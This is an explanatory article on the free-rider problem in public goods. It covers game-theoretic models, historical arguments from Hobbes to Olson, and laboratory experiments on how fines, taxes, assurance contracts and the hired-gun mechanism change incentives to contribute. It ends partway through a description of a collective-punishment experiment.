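# Free riding on public goods, and how taxes and legal penalties change the incentives

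## What free riding is and what a penalty is meant to change

The free-rider problem arises when every member of a group would gain if all contributed to a shared good, yet each member does better by leaving the others to contribute. Standard examples of such goods are street lighting, national defence, clean air and a well-stocked fishery. A free rider is someone who benefits from the good without contributing to it. If enough people free ride, the group gets too little of the good, or none. The oldest remedy is for a government to compel people to contribute, either by taxing them to pay for the good or by fining those who do not do their part. Philosophers were writing about the problem by the seventeenth century. Economists and game theorists put it into mathematical form in the 1950s, and experimenters have since tested it with real money.

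Some goods are easier to free ride on than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* calls a good excludable if someone can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A *public good* is neither excludable nor rivalrous. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her use leaves him no less light. The economist Paul Samuelson made non-rivalry central in 1954. A *common resource* is also non-excludable, but it is rivalrous. Fish in the sea are the usual example, and Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons" made the overuse of such resources famous.

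Technology and law can change which of these categories a good belongs to. A toll gate, for example, makes it possible to keep drivers who don't pay off a road. Free riding can also occur with goods that aren't strictly public. A tax-funded health service could turn non-payers away, and a bed occupied by one patient is unavailable to another, but people can still use the service while evading the taxes that fund it.

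People contribute to a shared good either by giving something up, as when they volunteer for military service, or by holding back, as when they pollute less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats the two cases as the same problem. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) likewise argue that although statutes mostly forbid acts rather than require them, preventing a public bad is in theory equivalent to providing a public good. Someone who litters a street that others keep clean free rides on their restraint, just as a tax evader free rides on other people's payments.

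### Three people with 20 points each

The standard model, and the standard experiment, is the *linear public goods game*. In Tyran and Feld's version three anonymous people have 20 points each. Each splits the points between a private account and a shared one. A point in the private account is worth one point to its owner. A point in the shared account pays 0.5 points to each of the three, whoever put it there. That 0.5 is the *personal return*, written *a* (researchers call it the marginal per capita return). If person *i* contributes gᵢ points, then

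payoff of *i* = (20 − gᵢ) + 0.5 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃).

If nobody gives, each person keeps the original 20 points. If all three give everything, the shared account holds 60 points and each person gets 0.5 × 60 = 30. A lone free rider, who keeps everything while the other two give everything, gets 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. A lone giver gets 0.5 × 20 = 10. The table shows one person's payoff for every combination of giving all and giving nothing.

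| | Neither of the others gives | One of the others gives | Both of the others give |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep all 20** | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| **Give all 20** | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In every column, a person earns 10 points more by keeping everything than by giving everything. Each point given returns only 0.5 to the giver, so giving just some of the points also earns less than keeping them all. The person's return from the others' contributions is the same either way. Keeping everything is therefore a *dominant strategy*, the choice that is best for a person whatever the others do. Tyran and Feld paid roughly $0.45 a point, so the 10-point difference was worth about $4.50.

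When all three keep their points, each ends with 20, and nobody can do better by changing alone, because a person who switched to giving would drop to 10. A set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone is an *equilibrium*, and this is the only one here. Everyone giving is not an equilibrium, since any one of the three could move from 30 to 40 by keeping the points. But all three prefer it to everyone keeping, because each ends with 30 instead of 20. It is also *efficient*, meaning it yields the largest total, 90 points compared with 60 when everyone keeps. With one free rider the total is 80, because the free rider gains 10 and the other two lose 10 each.

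For this trap to exist, the personal return must be below 1, or people would contribute out of self-interest. The return to the whole group, here 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, must also be above 1, or contributing would be a waste and nobody should want to compel it.

The same numbers also describe a situation where people contribute by not taking. All 60 points start in the shared account, and each person can withdraw up to 20. Each point withdrawn gives the taker 1 and reduces the payoff of each of the three people, including the taker, by 0.5. Leaving a point in the account is equivalent to giving one, so every payoff in the table stays the same.

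### Compulsion from Hobbes to Olson

Suppose the three players promise one another to give everything. The promise changes none of the payoffs, so each still gains 10 points by breaking it. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) held that agreements in general have this weakness: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". The good he had in mind was peace. Everyone is safer if all refrain from robbing and attacking one another, but a person who refrains alone is easy prey. So Hobbes wanted people to give their combined strength to a sovereign, either one ruler or an assembly, who would hold them to their agreements by fear of punishment. The threat was meant to make keeping an agreement serve each person's own interest, since he did not expect anyone to become less selfish.

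It may seem odd that people who would rather free ride should accept such a ruler. An older version of the encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2003), explains why they might. Nobody can free ride on whether a state exists, because it exists for everyone or for no one. A vote on a law that binds everybody has the same structure. Ask the three players whether all must give 20 points or nobody must, and the choice is between 30 and 20. The free rider's 40 is no longer on offer, so even a thoroughly selfish player votes yes. (This assumes that enforcement works and costs nothing, and that all three value the good equally. Real groups are rarely so lucky.)

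David Hume argued that large groups find it harder to cooperate than small ones. In a passage from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they own together, since each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, he says, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and struggle more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds this attention to group size in Hume but not in Hobbes. Hume's solution was government, because he thought magistrates have an immediate interest in the good of the people they govern and therefore build bridges and open harbours.

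In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) turned the point about size into a general theory. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not organise to pursue a shared interest without coercion or some separate incentive, even if they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. This contradicted a common assumption in political science that a shared interest is enough to make people organise. Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Ostrom, who studied how communities manage common resources.

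Olson gave several reasons why larger groups have more trouble providing public goods. The simplest is that each contributor's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods describes a game in which ten people have €10 each and the experimenter doubles the common pot before dividing it equally. Each contributed euro becomes two, and the giver gets back 20 cents. If everyone contributes all €10, each ends with €20, while a lone free rider would end with €28. With a million players and the same doubling, the giver would get back two ten-thousandths of a cent. Olson added that in a large group no member or small set of members is likely to gain enough from the good to pay for it alone, and that the costs of bargaining and organising rise with numbers and must be paid before the group gets any of the good. In a large group, nobody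 notices one missing contributor, so a member who stops paying need not fear that others will stop in response.

Olson's main evidence was the state. He observed that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can draw on patriotism, a common culture and everybody's need for law and order. This is suggestive, but a state that can tax has little reason to find out how much people would give voluntarily.

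On this theory, large groups need a *selective incentive*, a reward or punishment that depends on whether the individual contributed. Olson defined it as worth more to a person than that person's share of the cost, and he thought anything smaller would fail to mobilise a large group. His dictionary article *collective action* (Olson 2008) describes such devices as functionally equivalent to taxes. Unions, for example, make membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations collect most of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that affiliated cooperatives and insurers pay to farmers. Consumers and the unemployed also have common interests, but they have no comparable device and mostly remain unorganised.

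### What a remedy can alter

A group with a free-rider problem can change what people are able to do, the consequences of what they do, or what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first approach with a fence around a common pasture and the second with Hobbes's penalties. It takes its example of the third from Socrates, who held that acting unjustly is bad for the person who does it, so anyone who understood this would no longer want to free ride. Less ambitious ways to change what people want include spreading norms that make free riding shameful and giving people reasons to trust one another.

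Taxes and penalties mainly change people's options and the consequences of their choices. If an authority takes 20 points from each of the three players and puts them in the shared account, the players have nothing to decide, and each ends with 30. If it instead fines anyone who keeps points, players can still choose, but the payoffs in the top row of the table fall. The fine has to outweigh the 10-point advantage of keeping. In practice the two work together, because people can hide income or refuse to pay, and a tax with no penalty for nonpayment is close to voluntary.

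According to the encyclopedia, a group that spends resources on monitoring and punishment still produces its good less efficiently than a group of willing contributors would, so it has replaced a bad free-rider problem with a milder one. In the example, full giving raises the group's total from 60 points to 90, so a scheme that uses up more than 30 points leaves the three of them worse off than if they had done nothing.

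### How much people give without a penalty

The analysis so far assumes that players care only about their own points. Real players are more generous, at least at first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the experiments, total contributions are typically between 40% and 60% of the efficient level, and people give about half in one-shot games and in the early rounds of repeated games. In the three-person example, giving half would mean contributing 10 points each and receiving a payoff of 25, midway between the payoffs at the equilibrium and under full giving. Contributions then fall as the game goes on. Face-to-face talk raises them, which counts against Hobbes's view that bare promises are worthless.

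Laboratory experiments support Olson's claim about group size less well than his claim about incentives. Some early experiments found that people become less willing to give as groups grow, but the same summary cites later work by Isaac, Walker and Williams in which larger groups sometimes gave more. Size alone may matter less than the conditions that usually come with it, such as a tiny personal return from giving and the ease of going unnoticed.

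Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, cite evidence against the idea that giving falls because players slowly learn that they earn more by keeping their money. When the economist James Andreoni restarted the game, cooperation resumed. Players who had merely learned that giving nothing was the dominant strategy would have had no reason to start giving again.

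A better explanation starts from *conditional cooperators*, people who contribute if they expect enough others to do so. In *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, a survey of the field, Chaudhuri (2010) reports that many participants give more when they expect the group to give more on average. Fischbacher and Gächter add that many people want to give somewhat less than the others do. This is enough to produce the decline. Suppose each of three players starts at 10 points and then always gives 80% of what the others gave on average in the round before. Each player's contribution falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and reaches about 1.3 by the tenth round.

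Sources differ on how far contributions fall. In the encyclopedia's summary, they never quite reach zero, while Fischbacher and Gächter write that universal free riding eventually emerges. They also stress that most of the people who end up free riding are not selfish. If that is right, the case for a penalty does not depend on assuming that people are selfish, since contributions could fall most of the way to zero even in a group made up entirely of conditional cooperators.

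## Working out which kind of problem the group has

People hold back from contributing either because they hope to enjoy what others provide without contributing themselves, or because they fear that others will give nothing and their own effort will be wasted. In the three-person example, each reason has a weight of 10 points, so a fine of more than 10 removes both. In many groups the weights differ, and a fine can then remove one reason but not the other.

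### Two thresholds for a fine

In a two-player game, each player either cooperates (contributes) or defects (doesn't). T is the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates, R is the payoff when both cooperate, P is the payoff when both defect, and S is the payoff from cooperating alone. If T > R > P > S, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the two-player form of the free-rider trap. An authority can then impose a fine *f* on anyone who defects.

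| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T − f | P − f |

Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator if R > T − f, which means the fine f must exceed T − R, what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. It is the best reply to a defector if S > P − f, which means f must exceed P − S, what a player loses by cooperating alone. A fine above both thresholds makes cooperation dominant, so it is a *deterrent penalty*. A fine below both leaves defection dominant and, if the players meet only once, just makes the defectors poorer.

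A fine between the thresholds turns the dilemma into a different game. The table shows what a fine of 1.5 does to two groups. The original values of T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0 in group A, and 5, 3, 1 and 0 in group B.

| | A: the other cooperates | A: the other defects | B: the other cooperates | B: the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect and pay 1.5** | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

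Before the fine, a player in group A gained 1 by exploiting a cooperator and lost 2 by cooperating alone. The fine is larger than the gain but smaller than the loss, so each player now wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or stag hunt. In group B, the gain was 2 and the loss was 1, so each player now wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In each of the two pure equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. This is the game of *chicken*, named after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In both groups, cooperation is dominant only if the fine is above 2.

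Sometimes an authority can't set a fine that high. Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out what happens when a tax on defection rises in a large population whose members meet in pairs and gradually switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff. In chicken, cooperation grows smoothly with the tax. With group B's payoffs and a fine of f, the share of cooperators is f − 1 by their formula, so a fine of 1.2 gets 20% of people to cooperate and a fine of 1.8 gets 80%. In an assurance game with group A's payoffs, everyone ends up cooperating if the initial share of cooperators was above 2 − f, and everyone ends up defecting if it was below. A fine of 1.1 therefore works only if more than 90% already cooperate, while a fine of 1.9 works if more than 10% do.

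The outcome of an assurance game depends heavily on how many people cooperate at the start, so a temporary penalty can have a lasting effect. An authority could fine group A's defectors 2.5 until nearly everyone cooperates and then cut the fine to 1.5, and cooperation would hold. Helbing and Lozano mention taxes that vary over time as a way to guarantee this.

### When people fear wasting their effort

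Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, used a fine to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in the laboratory. Their 276 students first played ten rounds with payoffs of 60, 50, 40 and 10. In some groups the computer then took 12 points from anyone who defected against a cooperator. This lowered the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 60 to 48, just below the 50 for mutual cooperation. In the next round 50% of these players cooperated, compared with 15% in groups where the computer left the payoffs unchanged.

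That is a large effect for a small fine. But half the players still defected, which was the better choice if they cared only about points. Cooperating gave a higher expected score only if the partner's probability of cooperating was above 30/32, or about 94%. With half the players cooperating, a cooperator could expect 30 points and a defector 44.

Another flaw in the fine was that it spared pairs who both defected, so increasing it could not have made it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. A fine of more than 30 on every defector would have made cooperation dominant. A law that penalises non-contributors only when others have contributed has the same flaw.

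An authority can also leave the fine unchanged and guarantee that nobody's effort is wasted. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. Anything lower is useless, which makes this a *threshold problem*. A resident who helps while the others help gets 900, and one who stays home while the others build gets 950. If the others do nothing, staying home yields 0 and helping yields −100. Staying home is therefore dominant, but it is free riding only if the others build. If they don't, it just avoids a day's work that would achieve nothing.

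Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. Someone who turns up when the others stay away now gets 0 points instead of −100. People can still gain 50 points by free riding, but a fine of just over 50 would remove that advantage. Without the guarantee, the town would need a fine of more than 100.

The guarantee might even be enough by itself. Tabarrok, drawing on Sen and Schmidtz, imagines residents who would never knowingly free ride but don't know this about each other. Each would still stay home for fear of building alone. The conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments are in much the same position. Their payoffs in points form a dilemma, but their actual preferences make it closer to an assurance game. Feelings can also discourage cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people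 refuse to contribute, even where contributing would pay, because they hate being exploited. This lowers S in the two-player table, so the fine needed to make cooperation safe is larger than the money alone would suggest.

The mayor could go further and promise to build only if everyone in town agrees to help, an offer economists call an *assurance contract*. Free riding then becomes impossible because one refusal stops the project. Universal agreement is an equilibrium even among selfish people. But every resident gets a veto, and if signing up takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, people who expect someone else to refuse will stay home, and their absence stops the project. A majority vote on a compulsory levy offers nearly the same all-or-nothing choice without the veto.

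Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use a softer version, with refunds if pledges miss a target. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, imitated this in a laboratory. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project, and every project was worth more than it cost. With refunds alone, groups funded only 43.5% of projects. About 22% of participants pledged nothing in failed campaigns, compared with 9% in successful ones. Campaigns that started slowly tended to fail, and people who saw others hold back early were less likely to contribute later.

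Tabarrok proposes paying people who pledged to a project if it fails. In his example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a good worth $100 to each of ten people costs $800, and an entrepreneur asks each of them for $80. Suppose all ten must sign, and the entrepreneur promises $5 to every signer if anyone refuses. A signer gains $20 if the other nine also sign and $5 if anyone doesn't, while a person who refuses kills the project and gains nothing. Signing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, and if everyone sees this, the entrepreneur never pays the $5.

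In the crowdfunding experiment, a bonus of 20% of each pledge raised the success rate to 60.5%. The rate was 67% when the bonus applied only to pledges made in the first minute, although the difference could be due to chance. Under both schemes, at least a third of worthwhile projects failed. When the bonus covered the whole two minutes, many people waited until the last seconds and misjudged what the others would do.

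Outside the laboratory, the organiser may not know what the good is worth to people. Tabarrok analysed a case where each person's valuation is private and equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. In a large group, the contract that maximises the organiser's profit then fails half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, gives a similar reason for pessimism, which is that organisers can seldom identify many people who value a good above some minimum. Assurance contracts look most useful for goods such as a bridge or a dike, where the right size is fairly obvious and the beneficiaries are easy to find, but it is hard to see how one would pay for an army.

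### When one contributor is enough

A snowdrift blocks two drivers, and both can drive on if either one digs. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives the usual payoffs for this version of chicken: 5 for sitting in the car while the other digs, 3 each if both dig, 1 for digging alone, and 0 each if nobody digs. A driver who expects the other to sit still would rather dig than stay stuck, but both may stay stuck if each waits for the other to dig.

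The drivers need a way to settle who digs. A rota, a coin toss or a police officer who points at one of them would do. The chosen driver expects no help and so prefers to dig, even without a fine. A fine large enough to make both drivers dig would be wasteful, because the payoffs add up to 6 whether one digs or both do.

Assigning one player to contribute suits group B less well. The fine of 1.5 created its game of chicken, and the group still does best when both players contribute. Excluding the fine, the total payoff is 5 with one contributor and 6 with two. If the authority can cheaply raise the fine above 2, it should do that instead of choosing who contributes.

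*If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013) reports an experiment with fines in a snowdrift game and concludes that the size of the fine should fit the severity of the dilemma. Badly aimed sanctions can make matters worse, as in a model by Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, where sanctions can fall on cooperators as well as defectors. One of their examples starts as chicken, with payoffs T, R, P and S of 2, 1, 0 and 0.6. If the sanction takes 40% of a lone defector's payoff and 0.64 from a lone cooperator's, T falls to 1.2 and S to −0.04. Defecting is then the best reply to a defector as well as to a cooperator, so the sanction has turned a game in which somebody would contribute into a prisoner's dilemma.

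Garrett Cullity, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on free riding, argues that a free-rider problem need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone may prefer not to pay for a police service that millions of others support, yet would join a local vigilante group if there were no police. That person is better off contributing when few others do but not when many do, so neither choice is dominant. The police service can still be underfunded, because each taxpayer would rather leave the cost to the others. For someone designing a scheme, it therefore matters more how much people gain from evasion at the level of contribution the scheme is meant to sustain than whether they would gain from it in every situation.

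Cullity nevertheless excludes chicken from the free-rider problems, which may seem odd given how much the police case resembles it. The exclusion makes sense for the snowdrift, because one digger clears the road and the total payoff is as high as it would be with two, so the only dispute is over who digs. A police service, however, needs many contributors, and each one who drops out leaves it with less than it needs.

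### When the same people meet again

Neighbours and trading partners meet repeatedly, and a player who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, which could simply be the chance that there is a next round. Cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T − f now and P − f in every later round, or (T − f) + δ(P − f)/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good if

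δ ≥ (T − f − R) / (T − P).

With group B's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no fine, the required weight is 2/4 = 0.5. A fine of 0.5 lowers it to 1.5/4 = 0.375. That fine is below both one-shot thresholds, so it would change nothing between strangers who meet once. A mild penalty can still work among people who expect to meet again, because the fear of losing future cooperation already offsets part of the temptation and the penalty only has to offset the rest.

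In an experiment by Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2024), *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, pairs played a game with payoffs of 60, 40, 35 and 12, and after each round the same pair played again with probability 0.75. By the formula, cooperation needs a weight on the future of at least 0.8 without a fine, slightly above the players' 0.75, and at least 0.4 with the fine of 10 that the experimenters imposed in about half the matches. In the first round of a match, 19% of players cooperated without the fine and 46% with it. It is unsurprising that more than half still defected with the fine, because always defecting is an equilibrium in both versions. Even when repetition makes cooperation possible, players still have to expect each other to cooperate, much as in an assurance game.

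The fine made that belief harder to form, because someone who cooperates under threat of a fine reveals little about what they would do without it. Players changed partners after each match, and meeting a cooperator made them more willing to cooperate with the next person. The researchers estimated that replacing one past encounter with a defector by one with a cooperator raised cooperation by 10% when neither encounter involved a fine, but by only 5% when the cooperator had faced one.

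With group B's payoffs and a fine of 1.5, the formula gives a required weight of only 0.125, but this result depends on a threat that is no longer credible. The threat is that both players will defect for ever after a betrayal. That would give each of them −0.5 a round, and either could get 0 by cooperating instead. Once f exceeds P − S, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so neither player has reason to carry out the threat. A fine of 1.5 could therefore undermine cooperation that a fine of 0.5 had supported.

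The players could switch to another threat, in which the cheat must cooperate from then on while the victim defects. Both would comply because those roles are an equilibrium in chicken, and the threat would sustain cooperation for any weight of at least 1/7. But they would have to agree on who cheated first. Group A does not have this problem. Its loss from cooperating alone is larger than its gain from exploitation, so any fine large enough to remove the threat of mutual defection also makes cooperation dominant.

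## Choosing the form and size of the penalty

An authority that can see what every member contributes and always collects the penalties it announces still has to decide what to penalise and how much to take. If it catches only some free riders, the penalties have to be larger.

### Flat fines and charges by the point

The simplest penalty is a flat fine on anyone who doesn't contribute in full. Let E be each person's endowment and *a* the personal return. Someone who contributes everything gives up E and gets *a*E back from the shared account, so keeping everything is worth E − *a*E more than contributing, whatever the others do. A flat fine makes full contribution the dominant strategy if it is greater than

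E(1 − a).

In the three-person example, this is 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10. The fine can be smaller than the 20 points at stake because a contributor gets half of them back.

If the authority requires *s* points, the fine has to exceed *s*(1 − a), so a fine of 6 can enforce any requirement below 12. But if it requires all 20 points and fines only 6, a selfish player gives nothing, because the fine is the same for giving 19 points as for giving none. An authority that can impose only a small fine therefore collects more if it sets a requirement low enough for the fine to enforce.

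A charge on each point withheld avoids this problem. Keeping a point is worth 1 and giving it returns *a*, so the charge has to exceed 1 − *a*, which is 0.5 in the example. At a charge of 0.6, someone who keeps everything pays 12 and someone who keeps a single point pays 0.6. But the authority has to measure every contribution exactly, while a flat fine only requires it to know who fell short.

Larger groups may need larger penalties. Suppose the group's total return on a point stays at 1.5 and the members share it equally. The personal return is then 1.5 divided by the number of members, and the penalties must exceed these amounts:

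| Members | Personal return | Charge per point withheld | Flat fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 300 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 19.9 |

The threshold approaches 20 but never passes it. Olson's condition, that a selective incentive must be worth more than a person's share of the cost, is therefore almost exact for large groups and stricter than necessary for small ones. The threshold rises with group size only because each person's return falls. If a streetlight returned 0.5 per point to each of 300 residents, as it did to each of three, the threshold would still be 10.

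The size of the fine needed also depends on where the money goes. If the authority divides the fines equally among the three players, a free rider gets back a third of their own fine, so the fine has to exceed 15 rather than 10. In a group of 300 the refund is negligible.

### Fining every offender or only the worst

A fine just above the threshold makes contributing leave a person with more points than free riding, but it may still fail to deter free riders. With a fine of 11, a lone free rider ends with 29 points, one fewer than they would have had by contributing. The two contributors end with only 20 each, so free riding looks better if they compare themselves with the free rider. The fine would have to exceed 20 to leave the free rider worse off than the contributors.

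Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues (2011), in *Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas*, found signs that people do make this comparison. In their experiment, 184 students at Waseda University in Japan played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student received 24 points per round, the personal return was 0.35 and the fine was 12 points. By the formula, that fine can enforce any requirement below 12/0.65, or about 18.5 points. The researchers set the requirement at 12, 18 or 24 points. In some groups the computer fined everyone who fell short, and in others it fined only the lowest contributor, or everyone tied for lowest.

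| Requirement | Who pays the fine | Average contribution | Average earnings | Share of decisions that drew a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Everyone who falls short | 12.5 | 28.2 | 7% |
| 12 | Only the lowest | 12.3 | 28.1 | 7% |
| 18 | Everyone who falls short | 15.9 | 28.0 | 20% |
| 18 | Only the lowest | 12.4 | 26.6 | 20% |
| 24 | Everyone who falls short | 6.6 | 17.2 | 79% |
| 24 | Only the lowest | 14.6 | 26.9 | 24% |

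The 18-point requirement did no better than the 12-point requirement, although in theory it should have produced the highest earnings under both rules. Where the computer fined everyone who fell short, contributions under the 18-point requirement declined over the rounds, and by the end these groups earned less than those with the 12-point requirement.

Kamijo and colleagues suspect that players envy or imitate free riders. With a requirement of 12, a lone free rider and the three contributors each earn 24.6. With a requirement of 18, the free rider earns 30.9 and the contributors earn 24.9 each. The free rider would have earned 31.2 by contributing, but the others see someone who broke the rule and earned 6 points more than they did. In the 18-point groups, players gave an average of 18.1 points when no other member had given zero in the previous round and 9.1 when someone had. In the 12-point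 groups, the averages were 12.6 and 11.2. Groups with free riders may have differed in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it suggests setting either the fine well above the threshold or the requirement well below it.

The two rules gave very different results when the fine was too small to make a selfish player meet the requirement. If the computer fines everyone who gives less than 24, a selfish player gives nothing and pays the fine. If it fines only the lowest contributor, each extra point reduces the chance of being fined, and in equilibrium players choose randomly between 0 and 18, with an average of about 13.4. The students gave 14.6, more than twice as much as under the other rule. So an authority that can't raise its fine may do better by fining only the worst offender. Police officers do something similar when they stop only the fastest car, though usually because they can't stop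 every speeding driver.

### The hired gun

Andreoni and Gee (2011), in *The Hired Gun Mechanism*, also penalise only the lowest contributor, but their fine depends on how far that person's contribution is below the second lowest. The fine is just large enough to make the lowest contributor wish they had been second lowest. In the three-person example, it equals the gap between the two lowest contributions plus one point.

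Suppose the players give 0, 8 and 15. The shared account pays each of them 11.5, so before any fine they have 31.5, 23.5 and 16.5. The player who gave 0 is fined 8 + 1 = 9 and drops to 22.5, one point behind the player who gave 8. Giving 9 points would have been better for the fined player, who would have ended with 27 and no fine. But then the player who gave 8 would be the lowest contributor and would want to give 10.

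The same thing happens from any starting point short of full contribution. If several players tie for lowest and someone else gave more, each of the lowest pays the fine and can escape it by giving one more point. If all three tie below 20, each pays 1 point, and any of them can avoid it by adding a point at a net cost of 0.5. Full contribution is the only equilibrium. When everyone gives 20, nobody pays a fine, and a player who cut their contribution to 19 would save 0.5 but pay a fine of 2.

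Under the hired gun rule, a lone free rider among full contributors pays 21, about twice the flat fine that would have been enough. But the enforcer needs to know only the two lowest contributions, and fines stay small as long as people compete to avoid last place. The rule depends more on what players expect of each other than a flat fine does. A flat fine above 10 makes full contribution the best choice whatever the others do, whereas under the hired gun rule, a player who expects the other two to give nothing should give 1 point, not 20.

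Andreoni and Gee tested the hired-gun rule on 48 people, who were reshuffled into new groups of four every round. Each person had five tokens, worth $3 each if kept and $2 to every group member if contributed, so contributors got back two-thirds of what they gave up. Each person earned $15 if everyone free rode and $40 if everyone contributed everything. Over ten rounds without a penalty, people contributed 27% of their tokens and earned an average of $21.84. Over the next ten rounds, with the hired gun, they contributed 91% and earned an average of $36.77 after fines.

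One of the four sessions did noticeably worse than the rest. A third of its players repeatedly paid a fine and then did not raise their contribution in the next round. Even so, fines in that session came to only about 8% of gross earnings. The other players' best response was to give only slightly more than those players, which kept the gap between the two lowest contributions small and therefore kept the fine small.

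*Gun for Hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2011) reports a companion experiment with 144 people in which some groups had to pay to have an enforcer. Before each round, each member received four tokens worth 25 cents each and could put them into a hiring fund. If the group raised at least $2, the enforcer operated for that round. If it raised less, the members got their money back, much as in an assurance contract. Groups hired the enforcer 85% of the time and paid $2.68 on average, more than the $2 required.

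With this option, players earned an average of $35.44 a round. They earned $38.12 in rounds when their group hired the enforcer and $19.55 in rounds when it didn't. In other groups, players could punish one another directly by paying $1 to take $3 from someone else. They contributed almost as much but earned only $30.69, because they lost far more to punishment. In another version, players first spent ten rounds with only direct punishment. Some could then hire the enforcer as well. They did so 72% of the time and earned $31.87, compared with $22.89 for players without that option.

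These are gains of about 15% and 40%, but the conditions were favourable. The enforcer was a computer that made no mistakes, and each group paid a few dollars for a rule that, in theory, would make each of its four members about $25 better off.

The last point of the fine matters a great deal. In *Firing the right bullets*, Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2019) gave 332 people in Singapore a similar game, in most sessions with 20 tokens instead of five. They varied the extra amount that leaves the lowest contributor with less than the second lowest, and the fine that everyone pays when all tie below full contribution. In the 20-token games, contributions averaged above 90% of the endowment when both amounts were one token, when both were half a token, and when the extra amount was one token and the fine on ties was half a token.

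When the researchers removed the extra amount, so that the lowest contributor earned the same as the second lowest, contributions declined over time, although theory still predicted full contribution. Liu and colleagues think players struggled to find the right response because only a narrow range of increases in their contributions would have made them better off. The researchers' simulations of players who learn from experience showed the same decline. The lowest contributor was also now among the best-paid members of the group, as in Kamijo's experiment, which probably added to the decline.

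### When only the total is visible

An authority that can see the group's total contribution but not each member's can charge every member for each point the total falls short of 60. A player who withholds a point gains 0.5 but pays the charge on that point, so any charge above 0.5 makes full contribution the dominant strategy, just as an individual charge would.

This works in theory, but players can owe more than they own. If all three free ride, 60 points are missing and each player owes at least 30 but has only 20. If the authority takes only what each player has, a player whose two partners free ride ends up with nothing whether they contribute or not, so the penalty gives them no incentive to contribute. The authority also can't return the money in equal shares, because each player would get back exactly what they had paid.

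The economist Bengt Holmström made a general version of this last point in 1982, in work on teams whose members can't observe one another's effort. If the members divide everything the team produces among themselves, no way of dividing it gives all of them enough reason to work. Penalizing the whole team for missing its target can give them enough reason, but the money has to leave the team. Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* that this creates a commitment problem, because a team that has just produced something has no reason to destroy it or give it away. Either someone outside the team has to collect the penalty, or the members have to bind themselves to it in advance.

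Kathleen Segerson applied similar reasoning to pollution in 1988. A regulator can measure the pollution in a river without knowing how much came from each farm. Under her scheme, every polluter pays when pollution is above a target and receives money when it is below. Because the regulator also pays rewards, it can reduce the largest bills. Suppose the three players face a target of 30 points rather than 60, and each pays 0.5 for every point the group's total contribution falls below it and receives 0.5 for every point above it. (The rate has to be slightly higher to make contributing strictly better.) If everyone free rides, each owes 15, which they can afford. But if everyone contributes, the authority owes them 45 points in total, more than the 30 points that full contribution adds.

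A group can also face a flat fine if its total contribution falls below a target. For example, each of the three players could lose more than 10 points unless all of them contribute everything. The dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which a player does better by contributing only if everyone else does.

Duell and colleagues tested this kind of penalty in groups of four that stayed together for 50 rounds. Each player gave either all 20 tokens or none, with a personal return of 0.5. Players learned the exact total, but the information they got about each other's choices was wrong 40% of the time. Before each round, players said whether they wanted the group to commit to fining every member 20 tokens if anyone failed to contribute. The computer then applied the preference of one randomly chosen member.

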